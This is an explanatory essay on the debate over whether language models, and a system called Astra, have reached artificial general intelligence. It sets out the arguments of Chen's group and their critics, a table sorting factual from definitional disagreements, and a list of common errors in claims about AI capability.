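Some researchers thought AGI had been built years before the announcements about Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called language models general in 2023, and Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas still does. He says that what people can ask of a language model is "open-ended", and that current models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued similarly in January that earlier landmark systems, from the first neural networks to AlphaFold, each had one purpose, while language models turned out to have many.

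The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who work on machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, published the fullest academic version of the claim in *Nature* earlier in 2026. They argue that we should judge a machine's general intelligence as we judge a person's, by collecting increasingly demanding evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers. A system at the first tier can hold an adequate conversation. At the second, it wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any person does. Chen and his colleagues conclude that the best language models had reached the second tier, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

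Chen and his colleagues don't require perfection, a body or human ways of thinking for general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking was intelligent though he could barely move, and people have false memories much as models invent facts. This argument is strong against critics who demand more of machines than of people. It is weaker on learning, because most people remember what they learned a few days earlier and models don't. But people with severe amnesia can't retain new information either, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

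Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen's group has redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks cover familiar ones and companies train for them. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar answers. In one experiment, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, whereas people became cautious. This difference matters in practice because, for example, a pharmacist who knows when she is unsure will check before ordering.

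They also dismiss AI's solutions to problems on a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős as mostly rapid recombination of known techniques, and note that some of the problems were merely obscure. This argument is less convincing now, because the objection about obscurity does not apply to a problem as well known as Navier–Stokes.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint doesn't show that Astra fails a human-level definition, since a system could fall short of Goertzel in every respect and still match most people. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns and reasons much better than we do after reading far less, which is a reasonable research goal but a higher standard than human intelligence.

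Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be general.

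### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Suppose two sides agreed on the result of every test that anyone could run on a system. If they would still disagree about whether it was AGI, they disagree about the definition of AGI.

| Question | Fact or definition? |
|---|---|
| Are there easy mental tasks that a child can do and Astra can't? | Fact. Someone can give both the same tasks |
| Would one such failure rule out AGI? | Definition. Walsh seems to think so, and Chen's group does not |
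| Do language models remain reliable on unfamiliar problems? | Fact. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues expect them not to |
| Does it matter how a system reaches its answers? | Definition |
| Did Astra need more training text than a person reads in a lifetime? | Fact, and nobody disputes it |
| Does that disqualify it? | Definition. Bach says yes, and Agüera y Arcas says no |
| Can written notes preserve a year of lessons? | Fact |
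| Do such notes count as learning? | Definition. Brockman says yes |

The dispute over Chen's article involves both kinds, so more testing would settle only part of it. Walsh's bet with his hat would be easy to settle, but Agüera y Arcas could lose it and still call Astra general.

### Common errors

- Changing the definition halfway. Someone supports the claim with evidence of breadth, then predicts that the system will replace most workers.
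- Adding up several systems. The usual sign is a sentence that begins "AI can now" or "OpenAI's models can" and doesn't name the model.
- Quoting a score without its conditions. "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" needs a set-up, a level of effort and a date.
- Treating a test as proof because any AGI would pass it. A pharmacist should be able to add, but being able to add doesn't make someone a pharmacist.
- Treating one blunder as disproof. The evidence is typically a screenshot of an absurd answer, with no indication of how often the system gives such answers or how often people do.
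- Demanding more than any person can do. The critic would fail the proposed test, and so would everyone the critic knows.
- Counting effort as evidence. The only figures in Huang's post were about time and chips. One of them was also ambiguous, because a rack of the kind he mentioned holds 72 chips, and readers could not be sure whether he meant 100,000 chips or 100,000 racks.
- Relying on old results. A claim that "AI can't" do something often rests on an undated example from a model that its maker has since replaced.
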